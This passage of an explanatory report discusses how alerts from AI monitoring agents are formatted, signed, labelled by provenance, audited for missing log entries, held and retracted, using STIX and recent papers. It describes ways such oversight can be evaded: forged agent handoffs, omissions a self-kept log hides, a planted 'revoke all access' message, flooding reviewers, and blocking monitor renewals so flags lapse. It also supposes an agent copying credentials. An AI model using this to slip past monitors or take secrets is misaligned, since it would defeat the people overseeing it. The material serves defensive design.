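OASIS's sample indicator is for Poison Ivy, a program that gives attackers remote access to a computer. The indicator includes its creator and the file hash to look for, but no confidence figure, end date or link to observed data. A receiver that followed the format would treat it as valid today, more than ten years after its start date of 1 January 2016. That is reasonable for a file hash, because a malicious file remains malicious, but it would be a bad default for an internet address, which may belong to someone else within days.

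An indicator describes what to look for, whereas the alert about agent 12 reports that something happened. STIX has a separate incident object for such reports, but OASIS calls it a stub, and it adds only a name and an optional description to the common fields. Senders can attach more through extensions, and would need one to include the data behind a confidence figure.

The forwarding rules would prevent some double counting. A system that republishes an object without changing it must keep the original identifier and creator, so a receiver can recognise two copies of the same flag. If the system changes anything, it must issue a new object with a new identifier. Linking the new object to the old one is recommended but not required. Without the link, nobody could find the altered version if the original turned out to be wrong.

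In STIX, only an object's creator may revoke it, so a ticketing agent that followed the rules couldn't withdraw the monitor's flag. Revocation is permanent. STIX doesn't specify what receivers should do with revoked data, so one product might undo the actions it took on a revoked flag while another might only stop displaying it. If the creator is anonymous, the receiver needs some other way to confirm that the revocation is genuine.

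Optional fields are useful only if products at both ends support them. OASIS's *STIX 2.1 Interoperability Test Document Version 1.0* includes tests for sharing confidence, observed data and new versions, and a buyer could ask a vendor to pass them. How far a receiver can insist on the fields depends on its relationship with the sender. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems that one organisation governs, shared systems whose members have agreed on rules, and open environments with no central authority. A company can make all 12 fields mandatory for its own monitors, and a programme such as Lantern could write them into its rules, but a company that accepts flags from strangers has to work with whatever they send.

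### Signed outputs and handoffs

A signature lets a receiver confirm who sent an alert and that nobody changed it in transit. Liu and Yu (2026), in *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, propose signing the outputs of AI agents without giving the agents the key. The software that runs an agent computes a hash of each output, adds an expiry time and a single-use random number, and signs the whole record. The receiver checks that the signer is on a list of approved organisations, verifies the signature and recomputes the hash. It also rejects any record whose random number it has seen before, which stops an attacker from resending an old alert.

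Liu and Yu also propose a record of one agent handing work to another. If only the ticketing agent has to sign the handoff, an attacker who steals its key can forge an instruction from the monitor. When the two agents belong to different organisations, Liu and Yu require both organisations to sign, so the attacker would need the monitor's key as well. The disadvantage is that the handoff fails if the monitor's side is offline and cannot sign.

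The extra delay was small in the tests, which ran on a single computer. A task took 813 milliseconds on average with the double signature and 771 milliseconds with no evidence attached. The signed record added about 2 kilobytes. All 30 genuine handoffs passed, and the receiver rejected a forgery signed with only one key. Delays would probably be longer between separate companies on a public network.

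A valid signature doesn't make an output true or safe. Liu and Yu point out that if an attacker has manipulated an agent, the software will still sign its output. A signature on the Kenwood alert would have confirmed that it came from Omnilert, but wouldn't have shown that the object was a bag of chips. *AI Identity* (2026) notes a similar limit to records of an agent's origin, which can establish who built it and how, but not why it acts as it does.

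### Labels that follow the information

A signature on the original flag no longer protects the receiver once a language model has read the flag and written a summary of it. In *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems over Wireless Networks*, Hu, Guo and colleagues (2026) suggest giving each incoming message a provenance label that records its verified source. The label stays with the information when an agent stores it in memory or uses it to produce a new result. Before a protected operation, the agent checks the labels of the information that influenced the operation. The company could then rule that no summary may trigger a revocation, however confident the wording. Hu and colleagues simulate other parts of their design but not the provenance labelling.

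*SAFEFLOW* (Li, Zou and colleagues, 2025) uses similar labels to separate reading from acting. An agent may read information from a less trusted source but not act on it until a trusted verifier has checked its safety, its relevance to the task and its connection with earlier logged events. This closely resembles treating a flag as a lead to be checked before acting.

Participants in SAFEFLOW can also earn more trust through good behaviour, for example by reaching a score of 0.98. If that score were a plain average starting from even odds, 49 consecutive clean operations would be enough. A monitor that made a mistake in one of every 100 operations, on average, would have a 61% chance of completing 49 without one, so a company should probably ask for a much longer record before letting a monitor trigger revocations.

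The difficulty with labels is telling which information influenced a decision. A language model works from its whole context, so a cautious system has to assume that every message in it influenced the decision. One untrusted log line could then block every action, and staff would be tempted to loosen the policy.

### Separate types of evidence

Brömme (2026), in *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes*, separates the claims that a signed, time-stamped record can support. People often call such a record "verified" without saying what was verified. A hash can show that a file still matches the version that was hashed. A signature can show that a particular key signed it. A recorded approval can show that an approval was recorded, but not that the approver had authority or understood the consequences. Brömme wants each claim to come with its assumptions and what it leaves open. His model is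 conceptual, and he hasn't tested it in a working system.

None of these mechanisms shows that a log is complete. To measure gaps, Brömme divides the number of required events that appear in the log, M, by the number that should have occurred:

C = M / N(expected)

Suppose the company's file server and other tools recorded 412 commands from agent 12, and the transcript contains 409 of them. Coverage is 99.3%, but one of the three missing commands might be the important one. The 412 must come from outside the transcript, because a count based on the transcript alone would always give 100%. Coverage also can't reveal an event that neither the tools nor the transcript recorded.

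Zhao cites an experiment in which researchers introduced 28 omissions and false entries into a log kept by an agent's own software. A chain of hashes over that log exposed none of them, while a log kept outside the software exposed all 28. Zhao therefore wants a second system, such as an email gateway, to record every type of action with serious consequences.

*ClaimReceipt* (2026) has an agent's records commit to a set of entries, so that a checker can notice when one is missing. A monitor could do something similar by numbering its flags for each recipient. An access system that received flags 2206 and 2208 could then request 2207. *Actions with Receipts* (2026) ties each claim to the evidence it cites and to the events that led up to it. Doing the same for flags would stop a vendor from defending one with a line of the transcript that the monitor had not read when it raised the flag.

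### Rules for a missing field

A receiver should treat a missing field as unknown. It shouldn't assume that an alert without a confidence figure is certain, or that one without an expiry time is valid forever. A transcript without a request doesn't prove that nobody made one.

Zhao applies this rule to audits. The records may support a claim, contradict it or leave it undecidable, and if it is undecidable, the auditor names the missing record. In a hypothetical example, a firm requires a person's approval before its AI agent emails a document to an outsider. No surviving record shows approval for one email, but the firm has lost the log where that approval would have been recorded. Zhao classes the email as undecidable because it may have been approved, and reports the lost log as a separate failure.

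Disproving the claim that nobody authorised agent 12's copy also takes less evidence than supporting it. One authentic message from an engineer is enough to disprove it. To support it, the company would need complete records of every channel she could have used.

An auditor can conclude that a case is "undecidable", but the access system still has to choose a response at 14:08. In *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*, Sharma and Shah (2026) propose using a system's confidence to determine whether it proceeds, proceeds with a warning, retries, uses a fallback, escalates or stops. This confidence would be based on many kinds of evidence, but they leave the method of combining them to a later document. A single combined figure could also hide which field is missing, and the best response depends on which one it is.

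| Response | When it helps | When it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch the field | The sender still has it, and waiting costs little | Nobody recorded it |
| Seek corroboration | A source independent of the monitor would have recorded the event | The second source only repeats the first |
| Choose a smaller action | The remaining fields support it, and it would prevent most of the harm | The harm would happen anyway |
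| Place a hold that expires | Serious harm could happen before the evidence arrives | No evidence is on its way |
| Pass it to a person | The person can see or ask something that the system can't | The person would receive the same four words |
| Refuse | The subject is unclear, the signature is invalid, or the flag has expired | Inaction could be disastrous, and a safe hold is possible |

Whether the system should act before fetching the evidence depends on how quickly harm could occur. If a password has been copied, the system should place the hold first and fetch the transcript while the hold is in place. If an account might belong to a spammer, it can fetch the evidence before acting.

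A hold needs a rule for what happens when it ends. If it renews automatically, a five-minute pause can become an indefinite suspension that nobody decided to impose. If it always ends in release, an attacker can flood the reviewers with false alarms and wait for the hold to expire. A reasonable compromise is one renewal, allowed only if new evidence has arrived or a person has asked for more time. When the system rejects an alert, it should report which field was missing so that the sender can supply it or correct the next alert.

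### Four incomplete alerts

Suppose first that the alert about agent 12 is complete except that nobody kept the transcript. With the costs from the earlier pause example, a strong match is enough to justify revoking access, not just a smaller action. Doing nothing has an expected cost of about $27,000, compared with about $4,500 for revoking access.

If the company can change the database password for $500, that may be a better option, because the copied password becomes useless whether or not agent 12 stole it. This would make sense even for a weak match, where doing nothing has an expected cost of about $1,800. But changing the password wouldn't stop a compromised agent from copying another secret, so the access system should also pause the agent while someone phones the engineer.

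In another case, the transcript arrives without a confidence figure, the rule that triggered the alert or the monitor's version. The access system pauses the agent, searches the session and finds the engineer's request, which is enough to release the agent. The missing fields matter afterwards, because without knowing the rule, the company can't add the false alarm to that rule's record. If the same rule causes ten more, the company may not notice that they are connected.

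An alert without times is harder to interpret. Suppose it reaches the access system at 14:15, and the vault shows that the engineer changed the password at 14:10. If agent 12 copied the file at 14:07, the copy is now useless. If it copied the file at 14:12, the copy contains the new password. The file server's log can show which time is right without more information from the monitor. If it was 14:07, someone should still check who logged in to the database between then and 14:10.

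In the last version, the ticketing agent sends a message that reads "Agent 12 has stolen credentials. Revoke all access immediately." It has no identifier, signature or mention of a monitor. It could be a rewording of flag 2207, a separate finding or a forgery, so the access system should refuse the revocation and not count the message as corroboration. The system can search for an original flag about agent 12 and, if it finds 2207, follow that flag. If there is none, a person can ask the ticketing agent's owner where the message came from. A filter for planted orders, such as the one Koutidis and colleagues tested, might not help much, because genuine alerts also request actions.

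### Keeping the evidence and withdrawing the flag

The evidence has to last longer than the period in which anyone can challenge the action. Suppose an engineer has 30 days to object to a suspension, the company has 14 days to answer, and she then has 60 days to take the dispute to an outside body. If the vendor deletes transcripts after 90 days, the evidence will be gone two weeks before the last deadline on day 104.

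The access system can prevent this by requesting a hold on deletion whenever it acts. The company then needs to keep full transcripts only for those cases and for a sample of other sessions used to test the monitor. The access system should also save exactly what it received before it acted. Otherwise, a reviewer who reads the full transcript months later may wrongly conclude that the system ignored the engineer's request. The hold should end after the last deadline because, as Brömme notes, wider recording creates its own privacy and deletion problems.

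A retraction should include the flag's identifier, the reason for withdrawing it and a signature from someone entitled to do so. The reason affects what the receiver does next. If the monitor was wrong, the company should restore the agent's access and count the flag as a false alarm. If the flag was right but the engineer has since changed the password, the danger may have passed, but the flag still counts as correct.

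The monitor lists only its own recipients, so each system that forwards a flag has to keep a list of the recipients it adds and pass any retraction on to them. SAFEFLOW goes further by recording which steps depend on which others. When a step fails, it notifies the steps that relied on it and triggers a reversal or a new plan. In the invented example, a publishing system that had postponed a release because of agent 12's revocation would then receive notice that it could go ahead.

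A retraction doesn't help a recipient who overlooks it. Suppose the sender asks 15 recipients for confirmation and repeats the retraction once to anyone who hasn't replied. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of failing, the chance that at least one recipient misses the retraction drops from 54% to about 4%.

Even a careful list of recipients will miss people who learn of an alert from a screenshot or phone call. A short code on the alert would let anyone who heard about it look up its current status, as a police dispatcher could have done at Kenwood. An expiry time also limits the damage when a retraction never arrives, since the flag lapses at 14:38 anyway. But an attacker could then block the monitor's messages and wait for a genuine flag to lapse. The monitor should therefore renew its flag while a threat continues, and the access system should alert a person if the renewals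 stop without a retraction.
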